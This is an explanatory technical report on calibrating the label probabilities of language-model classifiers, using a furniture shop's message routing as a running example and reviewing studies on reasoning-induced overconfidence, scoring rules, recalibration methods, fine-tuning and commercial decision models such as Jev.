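ECE was 9.8 to 26.1 points higher for "own" answers. An increase was likely in this test because three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, so higher confidence was usually a mistake. But the bias also appeared on mathematics problems and on factual questions without listed options, where it raised average ECE by 6 to 18 points.

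Ownership bias doesn't easily explain why the template affects label probabilities, because the model hasn't given an answer yet when it computes them. The bias matters for the shop if the shop asks a model to check its own label in the same conversation.

### How an argument changes the label's probability

Suppose 70% of a certain kind of message belongs in delivery and 30% in billing, and the model can't tell which is which. A calibrated model that answers directly gives delivery 0.70. If it has to explain its choice first, it might argue for delivery in 70% of runs and for billing in the other 30%, and then give the label it argued for a probability of 0.99. Averaged over many runs, the probability of delivery has hardly changed:

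0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

But the shop sees only one run, and the model gives its final label a confidence of 0.99 whichever label that is. If the choice of argument is unrelated to the right queue, the label is right in only 58% of cases, the same as if it were drawn at random from the original probabilities. A calibrated model has become badly overconfident without any further training. The 0.99 is the probability of the label given the argument, so it leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. High confidence is justified only when the reasoning settles the question, for example by adding up the charges on an invoice.

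This also explains why the Apple study of base models found underconfidence after written reasoning. It measured confidence by agreement among runs, and runs can reach different conclusions even if the model assigns near certainty to its answer at the end of each one.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models on MMLU, comparing direct answers with answers given after at least three steps of reasoning. Reasoning made the models more accurate but raised ECE in five of them, from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o, ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11. The researchers then looked only at questions where a model chose the same option both ways. Accuracy on these questions was the same with and without reasoning, so only confidence could differ, and ECE rose in all seven models.

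Confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, partly because confidence in the right answers had started closer to 1 and had less room to rise. Confidence could rise even when the written reasoning didn't support the answer. For example, one model was asked which option was not a symptom of anaphylaxis. It wrote that a slow heartbeat was a symptom, then correctly chose it as the exception, with confidence about ten points higher than when it answered directly.

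The evidence closest to the shop's task comes from *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), an Apple paper. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues studied classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, or check whether an answer is faithful to its source. They interrupted the reasoning after each token and read the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless message, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

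Such errors are especially harmful to a service that can tolerate few false alarms. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning made it more accurate at the usual threshold of 0.5. After reasoning, some harmless texts had scores very close to 1, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excluded many unsafe texts. The result reversed on one dataset where reasoning left few false alarms, and QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without.

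Written reasoning can also remove information about close cases. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked models to score texts from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of every score. When GPT-4o wrote its reasoning first, the standard deviation of its scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Llama 3.1 8B's average scores identified the better of two texts 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it. However, reasoning helped the smaller models when they compared two texts directly.

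Seeing one model's reasoning can also make another model more likely to accept its answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B judged DeepSeek V3.1's answers to one set of questions. About 36% of the answers were right, but Qwen3-8B accepted 64% of them when it saw only the answers and 94% when it also saw the reasoning.

### Why some reasoning improves confidence

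Reasoning looks more helpful in studies of stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Every model explained its answer and then chose one of ten confidence ranges. The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for the chat model GLM-4, at almost the same accuracy.

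The exact count is doubtful because the paper's main tables show identical results on every test for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, which is probably a copying error. Most of the other comparisons also favour the reasoning models, so the general result probably holds.

The ordinary chat models also explained their answers, so the study compares two kinds of reasoning. To find the cause of the difference, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it again for an answer and a confidence range. NonambigQA is another set of factual questions.

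| Reasoning the model received | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives from the model's reasoning, so that it led straight to the answer, left the model about as poorly calibrated as it was with no reasoning, but barely changed its accuracy. Similarly, Tian and colleagues had found that asking GPT-4 for several guesses reduced its overconfidence on harder questions. The ordinary models that Fu and colleagues tested probably wrote mostly one-sided arguments, which may partly explain the conflicting results.

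Another reason is that the studies measured different signals. Chegini and colleagues tested both label probabilities and stated confidence on QwQ-32B, again allowing 1% false alarms. Reasoning reduced the share of unsafe texts caught from 30.6% to 16.8% with label probabilities, but raised it from 10.0% to 15.5% with stated confidence. A stated number can reflect doubts that the model has written down, whereas the label's probability mostly reflects the conclusion. Label probabilities without reasoning still caught the most unsafe texts.

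Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, and calibration did not necessarily improve. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) finds that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning, they became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned more. Moving from low to high reasoning raised o3-mini's ECE by 7 points and Claude's by 2. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning also increased overconfidence when models classified how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models on trick questions, but cautions that it may not be general.

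The usefulness of a reasoning model's confidence also depends on how the model was trained and when its confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways. One copy was trained on a larger model's correct solutions, and another with GRPO, using a reward for right answers. The third was trained with on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

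The researchers measured a model's confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. They tested whether confidence before the reasoning began predicted which problems the model would solve. After the reasoning, they compared a vote among all of the model's solutions with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
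|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the GRPO model tended to start out more confident on problems it later got wrong. After it had finished its solutions, though, its confidence was the most useful of the four for choosing among them. These are rankings on mathematics problems, and two of the four tests have only 30 problems each, so the pattern may not appear in a model that sorts messages. But a shop that measures a model's confidence before it reasons shouldn't assume that the result still holds afterwards.

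### Grading that makes guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still give confident wrong answers after post-training partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to prefer the one that guesses.

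Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper mistakenly says 2) and 9 points for 0.9.

The shop's original prices give the same rule. Compared with paying $1 for a review, accepting a right label saves $1, and accepting a wrong one loses $4, which is the $5 cost of the mistake minus the $1 saved on the review. A penalty of 4 gives a threshold of 0.8, as before. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the same penalty to score products that answer questions from a collection of documents.

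Such a rule gives a model a reason to decline, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. Moon tested small open models and found that they responded to the wording of the instruction but hardly at all to the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point.

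Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Moon reports that the models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

### Does the argument apply to a classifier?

The argument about guessing assumes that a model can decline to answer. The shop's model has to choose one of four queues, and choosing "other" doesn't count as declining, because "other" is the correct queue for some messages. The model must therefore guess on ambiguous messages. This does no harm if its probabilities are calibrated, because the shop's software can send the doubtful labels to a person.

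A test that counts only correct labels gives a calibrated model and an overconfident one the same score if they choose the same labels, so it neither rewards nor detects overconfidence in label probabilities. Developers may therefore not notice it, especially since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent model reports.

Kalai and colleagues' theory also treats fixed options differently. For open questions, they prove that a base model that never makes an error must be miscalibrated in their sense. An example is a model that always says "I don't know". When there are C options, exactly one of them right, and no way to decline, they prove instead that

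error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × e

Here e is the lowest error rate that a model of the same kind could achieve when judging whether a single option is right, if half of the options it sees are right. For the shop's four queues, the factor is 1.5. The formula doesn't include calibration, so these errors come from the difficulty of recognising the right queue, whether or not the model is calibrated.

Grading has a more direct effect on label probabilities when developers use it as a reward in training. A reward for right answers sharpens the probabilities, as described earlier, and a penalty for mistakes can make this worse if the model has to choose a label. In the earlier example, where label A was right 70% of the time and B 30%, a penalty of 4 changes the average rewards from 0.7 and 0.3 to

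A: 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5

B: 0.3 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.5

The difference grows from 0.4 to 2. With a drift penalty of β = 1, the probability of A would end at 0.945 instead of 0.777. GRPO would cancel this effect because it rescales the rewards. If the model could also answer "I don't know" for a reward of zero, that would be the best choice, as it should be when A is right only 70% of the time and the threshold is 0.8.

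A model trained this way would learn when to decline at only one threshold, so the shop would need a different model if its costs changed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) aims to train a single model to follow any threshold given in the prompt. It describes an earlier attempt that failed, and the researchers who made that attempt blamed the noise from mixing thresholds across the whole range.

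In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B could decline to answer multiple-choice questions, but usually did so only when its confidence was below about 39%. If it had learned only to maximise ordinary test scores, it would never have declined. However, it still answered many questions it was more likely to get wrong than right. When the prompt stated a confidence threshold, the model followed it only partly.

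For a classifier that returns probabilities, a proper scoring rule discourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues' penalty does, but needs no "I don't know" option. Artificial Analysis's Decision Score, for example, averages a rescaled version of that penalty over every threshold.

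## Repairing the probabilities and what each repair costs

If the furniture shop's model is overconfident, the shop can correct the confidence values, change the prompt or retrain the model. The table lists the main options, starting with those that cost the least to run.

| Repair | What it needs | Accuracy | Added delay | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | scores and a few dozen labelled messages | same | none | none |
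| Platt or isotonic correction | scores and up to a few hundred labelled messages | same, or slightly changed if each label has its own correction | none | none |
| Showing the model its answer as the user's | a different prompt | same | a second request | about double |
| Supervised tuning | a model the shop can train, and hundreds or thousands of labelled messages | usually higher | none | hosting the tuned model |
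| Reinforcement learning with a confidence term | the same, plus more computation for training | usually higher | time to write the reasoning or the confidence | hosting, plus the extra tokens |

### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples. The message about the parcel had scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. With T = 2, the scores become 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07. Logprobs can replace the scores in this formula, because the two differ only by a constant.

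Temperature never changes which label comes first, so accuracy stays the same. With two labels, it also keeps the messages in the same order of confidence. The probability of the first label is then

q_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_1 − z_2) / T))

which rises with the gap between the scores whatever T is, so AUROC doesn't change. With more labels, the order can change. Suppose one message has probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and another has 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01. The first has the higher confidence, but at T = 2 its confidence falls to 0.39 and the second's only to 0.44.

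Platt scaling, also called logistic correction, adds a shift. If p is the original confidence, the corrected value is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)))

The developer again chooses a and b to minimise log loss. With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

The shop's model gave confidence values of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to labels that were right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The best temperature for these values is about 1.4, which changes them to 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57 and reduces ECE from 0.07 to 0.02. Temperature scaling can't remove the remaining error because it leaves a confidence of 0.50 unchanged, so no finite T can lower 0.60 to 0.50. Platt scaling with a = 0.87 and b = −0.35 gives 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, which removes the error.

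Either correction would be enough for the shop. When a review costs $1 and a mistake $4, the threshold is 0.75, and both methods lower the probability of the 300 messages at 0.80 to below that. This saves the shop the $60 per 1,000 messages that overconfidence cost it. Labelling 50 messages at $1 each would cost $50, which the shop would recover within the first 1,000 messages.

Isotonic correction doesn't assume any particular curve. It finds the function m that minimises

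Σ_i (y_i − m(p_i))²

on the labelled examples, on the condition that m never falls as p rises. Suppose labels at 0.80 are right 70% of the time and an equal number at 0.85 are right only 66% of the time. The method merges the two groups and gives both 0.68. This lets it follow any rising curve, but it creates ties, and with few examples it partly follows chance.

### Which correction works best

The largest comparison, CalArena (Berta et al., May 2026), covers 1,791 experiments on predictions from tabular data and images. With two classes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling and two similar methods that add a third parameter, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. With more classes, the best method was structured matrix scaling, which adjusts each label's score using the scores of all the labels and penalises large adjustments.

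The gains depended heavily on the classifier. For older models that sort tabular data into two classes, even the best methods hardly improved on the original probabilities. For image classifiers with many classes, structured matrix scaling reduced the Brier score by 0.052 on average. Temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter, reduced it by 0.041, about four fifths as much.

CalArena also shows why ECE is a poor metric for choosing a correction. One method sorts predictions into bins of equal size and replaces each confidence with the share of positive cases in its bin. On the older models for tabular data, this method reduced ECE more than any other but had the worst Brier score, worse than no correction. Isotonic correction improved the Brier score on the same models but made log loss much worse, probably because it can return probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

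CalArena includes no language models, so its ranking may not carry over to them. Estienne and colleagues tested two language models on five text classification tasks. They measured log loss, where lower is better, and scaled it so that ignoring the text and always using each class's overall share as its probability scores 1. On Banking77, where the task is to sort customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.24 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.62. Both chose the correct label much more often than chance, but their probabilities were worse than those fixed shares.

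Temperature scaling was often not enough to repair this. Adding a separate shift for each label worked significantly better:

q_k = exp(a × z_k + b_k) / Σ_j exp(a × z_j + b_j)

The likely reason is that a language model gives some labels too much probability regardless of the message, and no temperature can correct that. If the shop's model rarely chose "billing", a positive b for billing would raise that label's probability on every message. For the message about the parcel, a shift of 1.2 would change the label from delivery to billing. Such shifts can therefore change accuracy, and in these tests they usually improved it.

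*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from tests on nine datasets. Platt scaling and beta calibration often cut its version of ECE from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but the corrected values were almost all alike, so the paper recommends temperature scaling, which preserves discrimination. But Platt scaling with a positive a also preserves the order of the confidence values. It includes temperature scaling as a special case, so its log loss on the fitting examples can't be worse. When its values bunch together, the original confidence probably contained little information about which answers were right, so the differences that temperature scaling preserves mean very little.

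### How many labels a correction needs

Smaller studies of language models test how many labelled examples each method needs, which CalArena doesn't. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) corrects the confidence of Laya, a decision model, and groups its questions by type and number of options. To cut the average ECE by at least 35%, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled examples per group, Platt scaling 20, a histogram 40 and isotonic correction 80.

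Temperature scaling needs the fewest labels, but Platt scaling works better when more are available. Temperature scaling reduced Laya's ECE to 0.089 with 10 examples per group and only to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 examples and reached 0.046 at 320.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) finds that just 50 labelled examples help substantially on mathematics questions, although two of its datasets needed more for a stable improvement. Isotonic correction often reduced ECE the most. A shop that has already labelled 1,000 messages could fit the correction on half of them and check it on the rest.

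A correction fitted on one kind of message may not suit another. Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and the subject stay the same, and expect worse probabilities if, say, a developer later adds worked examples to the prompt. The shop should therefore refit the correction whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### Changing only the prompt

A shop without labelled messages can still reduce ownership bias, the extra confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when an answer was presented as the model's own. The software starts a new conversation, presents the label as the user's suggestion, and asks whether it is right, instead of asking "Are you sure?" in the original conversation. In their tests, this lowered average confidence by 8 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and how the question was asked.

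The label stays the same, but the check needs a second request, which roughly doubles the latency and the price. The label probability doesn't need this repair, because the model computes it before it answers. Changing the prompt is most useful when a provider returns no logprobs or the model reasons before answering.

It also leaves much of the overconfidence in place. Even when the user supplied the answers, the confidence values for the four options added up to well over 100%. The shop could ask about all four queues and divide each value by the total, but for GPT-4o on short news articles, the four extra requests would raise the price from $276 to roughly $1,570 per million. The shop has no fitted number to update when the messages change, but it must still label some of them to find out how much overconfidence remains.

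### Supervised tuning

Training with log loss on the correct labels addresses the problem more directly, because log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, this training removed most of a post-trained model's calibration error.

Xiao and colleagues used 3,000 multiple-choice questions to recalibrate the four chat models they had found overconfident. Their method, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, was in practice ordinary supervised tuning on the answer letter, since adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference. The table gives ECE for new questions from the same three datasets and for ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions the models hadn't trained on.

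| Model | Same datasets: before, temperature, tuning | ARC-Challenge: before, temperature, tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 |

Tuning worked better than temperature scaling on all four models when the test questions resembled the training questions. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did slightly better on two of the four. Tuning also raised accuracy by one to four points on the original datasets, and comparisons of the models' ordinary chat answers showed no general decline.

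A second version trained the models to predict the text of the questions as well, and included the calibration penalty. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on the original datasets but by only two to eight on ARC-Challenge, so most of the gain was specific to the original datasets. ECE was higher than with the simpler method for all four models, on both the original datasets and ARC-Challenge. When Xiao and colleagues trained with the calibration penalty alone, accuracy fell to 25% with an ECE near zero, because the model had learned to guess at random among four options with about 25% confidence.

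Supervised tuning can also make a model overconfident. Estienne and colleagues found that models tuned on small sets of labels overfitted their training examples and became too confident on new ones. Temperature scaling fixed this, but only when they fitted the temperature on examples the model hadn't trained on. A tuned model is already calibrated on its training examples, so fitting the temperature on them would give a T of about 1 and change almost nothing.

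Setting some labels aside permanently would waste them, so Estienne and colleagues trained twice:

1. Tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Fit the temperature on the other 30%.
3. Tune the original model again, this time on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the model from step 3.

This gave the best or nearly the best probabilities on all five tasks, with training sets of 32 to 2,464 examples. After tuning, a single temperature worked better than the corrections with separate shifts, which suggests tuning had already removed the model's preference for certain labels.

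A tuned model takes as long per token as the original model of the same size, but each request can be faster and cheaper because the prompt no longer has to describe the task. The added costs are for labels, training and the server. Xiao and colleagues needed only two graphics processors for training because they updated a small set of added weights. For a shop with 1,000 messages, renting a server to host the tuned model would probably cost more than training it.

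### Rewards that include confidence

Developers who need reinforcement learning for accuracy can change the reward instead. Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model, which favours high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, reduced calibration error. But this kind of reward does little to encourage intermediate confidence values. If the reward rises steadily with confidence on good answers and falls at the same rate on bad ones, the expected reward for an answer that is right 70% of the time is highest at full confidence.

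Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by subtracting a Brier term. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability a, the expected reward is

a − [(c − a)² + a(1 − a)] = a² − (c − a)²

The last term is zero only when c = a, so the model scores best when it reports the true probability that its answer is right. The first term grows with a, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier example, label A was right 70% of the time and B 30%. On average, answering A with a confidence of 0.70 scores 0.49, answering A with 0.99 scores 0.41, and answering B with 0.30 scores 0.09.

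Some proper scoring rules would not work here. If the reward used log loss, an answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward for being wrong.

Damani and colleagues report better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions absent from the training data. However, the reward repairs only the confidence that the model writes down. When the model reports its confidence honestly, A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's, the same gap as under the ordinary reward, so training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would still push the label probability of A to 0.992. A shop that uses such a model therefore has to read the written number, and wait and pay for the tokens needed to produce it.

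### Amazon's method for classifiers

Yaldiz and colleagues tried to repair the label probability itself. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two tasks, labeling messages as safe or unsafe and answering multiple-choice commonsense questions, with 500 examples for each. Models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, reasoned before giving a label, while the supervised models answered directly.

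They first looked for answers with moderate confidence, which a reward could reinforce, and found almost none. They sampled 64 answers to each question from the original models, and at least about 95% of the answers gave their label a probability above 0.99. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning for a different label, the model switched its answer at least 92% of the time and was usually just as certain. As in the earlier example, the label's probability did not include the chance that the reasoning was wrong.

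Their method therefore adds a separate loss for the label token. After a right answer, the target is a probability of 1 for that label. After a wrong one, the target is an equal probability for every label. With two labels, this pushes the model towards calibration. Suppose that, after some piece of reasoning, A is right with probability a and the model gives A a probability of p. It chooses A correctly with probability pa, which sets A's target to 1. It answers wrongly with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a, which sets the target to ½. When it chooses B correctly, the target is 0. The average target is

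pa + ½[p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a] = (p + a) / 2

Training moves p towards this average, so it comes to rest only when p = a.

With more labels, the calculation settles on a probability that is too low. If the true probabilities for the message about the parcel were 0.70 for delivery and 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01 for the other labels, the calculation would end with about 0.50 for delivery. Real training stops well before that point because Yaldiz and colleagues give the extra loss a weight of only 0.001.

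The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged over the three model sizes. The models were trained on OpenAI Moderation and CommonsenseQA, so the XSTest and OpenBookQA results show accuracy and calibration on datasets not used in training.

| Training | OpenAI Moderation | XSTest | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4%, 0.193 | 79.8%, 0.189 | 75.0%, 0.226 | 86.3%, 0.123 |
| Supervised tuning | 86.5%, 0.042 | 83.0%, 0.090 | 76.3%, 0.074 | 86.9%, 0.046 |
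| GRPO | 88.5%, 0.113 | 84.6%, 0.153 | 79.8%, 0.187 | 91.1%, 0.077 |
| GRPO with the extra loss | 88.9%, 0.076 | 85.4%, 0.103 | 78.4%, 0.131 | 92.5%, 0.030 |

The extra loss reduced GRPO's calibration error on all four datasets and lowered accuracy only on CommonsenseQA. Models trained with supervised tuning were still better calibrated on three of the four, though some of that advantage may come from their answering without reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues chose the version of each trained model with the best test results, so the figures for all three kinds of training are probably slightly too good.

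A larger weight on the extra loss isn't always better. For the smallest model, a weight of 0.005 reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.160 to 0.043 but raised it on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096. Yaldiz and colleagues see the increase as a loss of robustness on new data. Underconfidence could also explain it, since OpenBookQA has four options and the model answered 90% of the questions correctly.

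A simple correction of the scores was at least as effective as training with the extra loss. On OpenAI Moderation, isotonic correction of the ordinary GRPO models reduced their average ECE to 0.046, compared with 0.076 for the extra loss alone and 0.033 for the two combined. On XSTest, with the correction still fitted on OpenAI Moderation, average ECE was 0.085 with the correction alone, 0.103 with the extra loss alone and 0.049 with both. The correction transferred unevenly to XSTest, reducing the largest model's ECE from 0.135 to 0.016 but the 4-billion-parameter model's only from 0.122 to 0.110.

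For a shop, the extra delay may matter more than these differences. The GRPO models could write up to 256 tokens before the label. An 8-billion-parameter model running alone on a fast graphics processor takes roughly 5 milliseconds per token, so this could add as much as 1.3 seconds per message. Supervised tuning is about two points less accurate on OpenAI Moderation but adds no delay.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

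The main doubt about training a model to know when it is right is whether the skill extends to unfamiliar material. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Whole topics were kept out of training, so a model might be tested on ophthalmology after training on other branches of medicine.

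The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on the new topics was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The improvement reflects a change of method as well as the training, because the models wrote out their confidence as text before training and used an added output layer afterward.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers. If H is the entropy of the probabilities over M options (−Σ p ln p), then

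consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. The message about the parcel has a consistency of 0.46. Consistency doesn't depend on which option is right, so a model that always makes the same mistake has a consistency near 1 and an accuracy near 0.

On new kinds of arithmetic, which closely resembled the training problems, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5 9B, their correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong answer. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when the models were tested on science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions,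 the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

On unfamiliar material, this kind of training may add little for a classifier that returns label probabilities, because those probabilities already show how consistent the model's answers are. The trained models could also no longer answer questions, so anyone using one would have to run the original model as well. Running both at the same time would roughly double the computation but add little delay.

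The study covers only small models answering factual questions without reasoning, and it measures correlation, not calibration. It therefore doesn't contradict the results on XSTest and ARC-Challenge, where supervised tuning improved ECE on new datasets. A model that is too confident everywhere can learn to lower its confidence overall, and that may transfer well, but learning which of its confident answers are wrong seems to require examples similar to those it will classify.

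Suppose the furniture shop starts sending every complaint about an assembly service to "other", while the model assigns them all to "delivery" with high confidence. A fresh sample of labelled messages would reveal the mistake. A temperature or a model trained on other companies' messages would not, because the model's probabilities don't mark these messages as doubtful. With 100 labelled messages and an accuracy near 80%, the shop could measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy to within about eight percentage points. At $1 per label, the check would cost $100.

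## Decision models tested by their users

A decision model is supposed to spare the furniture shop most of these repairs, because its provider promises fast answers with already calibrated probabilities. TypeSafe launched Jev in September 2026, and Perplexity, Liquid AI, Cloudflare and OpenAI released rivals within weeks. Users and researchers have since tested several of these models.

### What TypeSafe promises

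Jev takes a text with questions about it and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Almeida states a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At that price, the text of a million news articles of 106 tokens each would cost $4.45, less than the $5.73 that DistilBERT cost. The actual bill would be higher because the questions and their options also count as input.

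TypeSafe generally runs its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its service is based, so the latencies it reports include little network delay. Almeida also admits that the company can't prove that its price is unsubsidised.

TypeSafe calls its training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" and says it optimises for honest probabilities instead of human preferences or checkable answers. The company hasn't published the reward, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a proper scoring rule, like the reward with a Brier term that Damani and colleagues tested. Even a proper scoring rule would favour true probabilities only on TypeSafe's training data, so Molas doubts that TypeSafe's probabilities can be calibrated for every customer.

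Almeida explains "calibrated" as meaning that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which describes discrimination. The shop's own model is more accurate when it is more confident, yet it is overconfident at every level.

### What outsiders infer about Jev

In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (2026), Hume tried to work out Jev's design from 10,000 requests. Hume concluded that Jev probably uses a pretrained language model, reads the text once for all the questions, and takes the probabilities directly from the model's internal representations. Raschka calls a similar attempt to explain the method an "educated guess".

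*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) quotes TypeSafe as saying that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM". This seems to contradict Hume, unless TypeSafe uses "LLM" only for models that generate text. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that TypeSafe has given no technical account that would let anyone check how Jev evaluates its questions. One timing test suggests that extra questions add little time. Asking for all 17 labels of a contract instead of one raised the median delay only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds, although network delay could have hidden part of the difference. Both medians are well above TypeSafe's stated range.

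When researchers exactly repeated a test of Jev that had produced 510 labels, four of the labels changed. Jev's performance also fell when Sun and colleagues swapped the option names "yes" and "no" between two descriptions, so that each name stood for the opposite meaning. Its AUROC dropped from 0.815 to 0.581. Developers should therefore give options names that agree with their descriptions.

According to *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev also returns a "confidence" value, which it calculates from the option probabilities. This value therefore contains no information about the message beyond those probabilities.

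Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers on decision models and found no evidence that the typed format itself makes a model more accurate than reading label probabilities from an ordinary model. Only five of the 27 papers that evaluated a model clearly included this comparison. In the closest comparison, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B both as a decision model and as an ordinary one. The decision model had an AUROC of 0.972 and the ordinary model 0.950, and both had an ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling.

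Similarly, most of the speed advantage comes from limiting the output to one token. Zhou and colleagues found that reading the options' scores was 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as normal generation, but only 1.03 times as fast as making the same model generate a single permitted token. A team that runs its own model could therefore get most of this speedup without a decision model.

### Agreement with larger models

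TypeSafe's launch figures of 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper than large chat models come from its own tests of business workflows. paddo (2026), in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, notes that these tests measure agreement with the average of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, not correctness.

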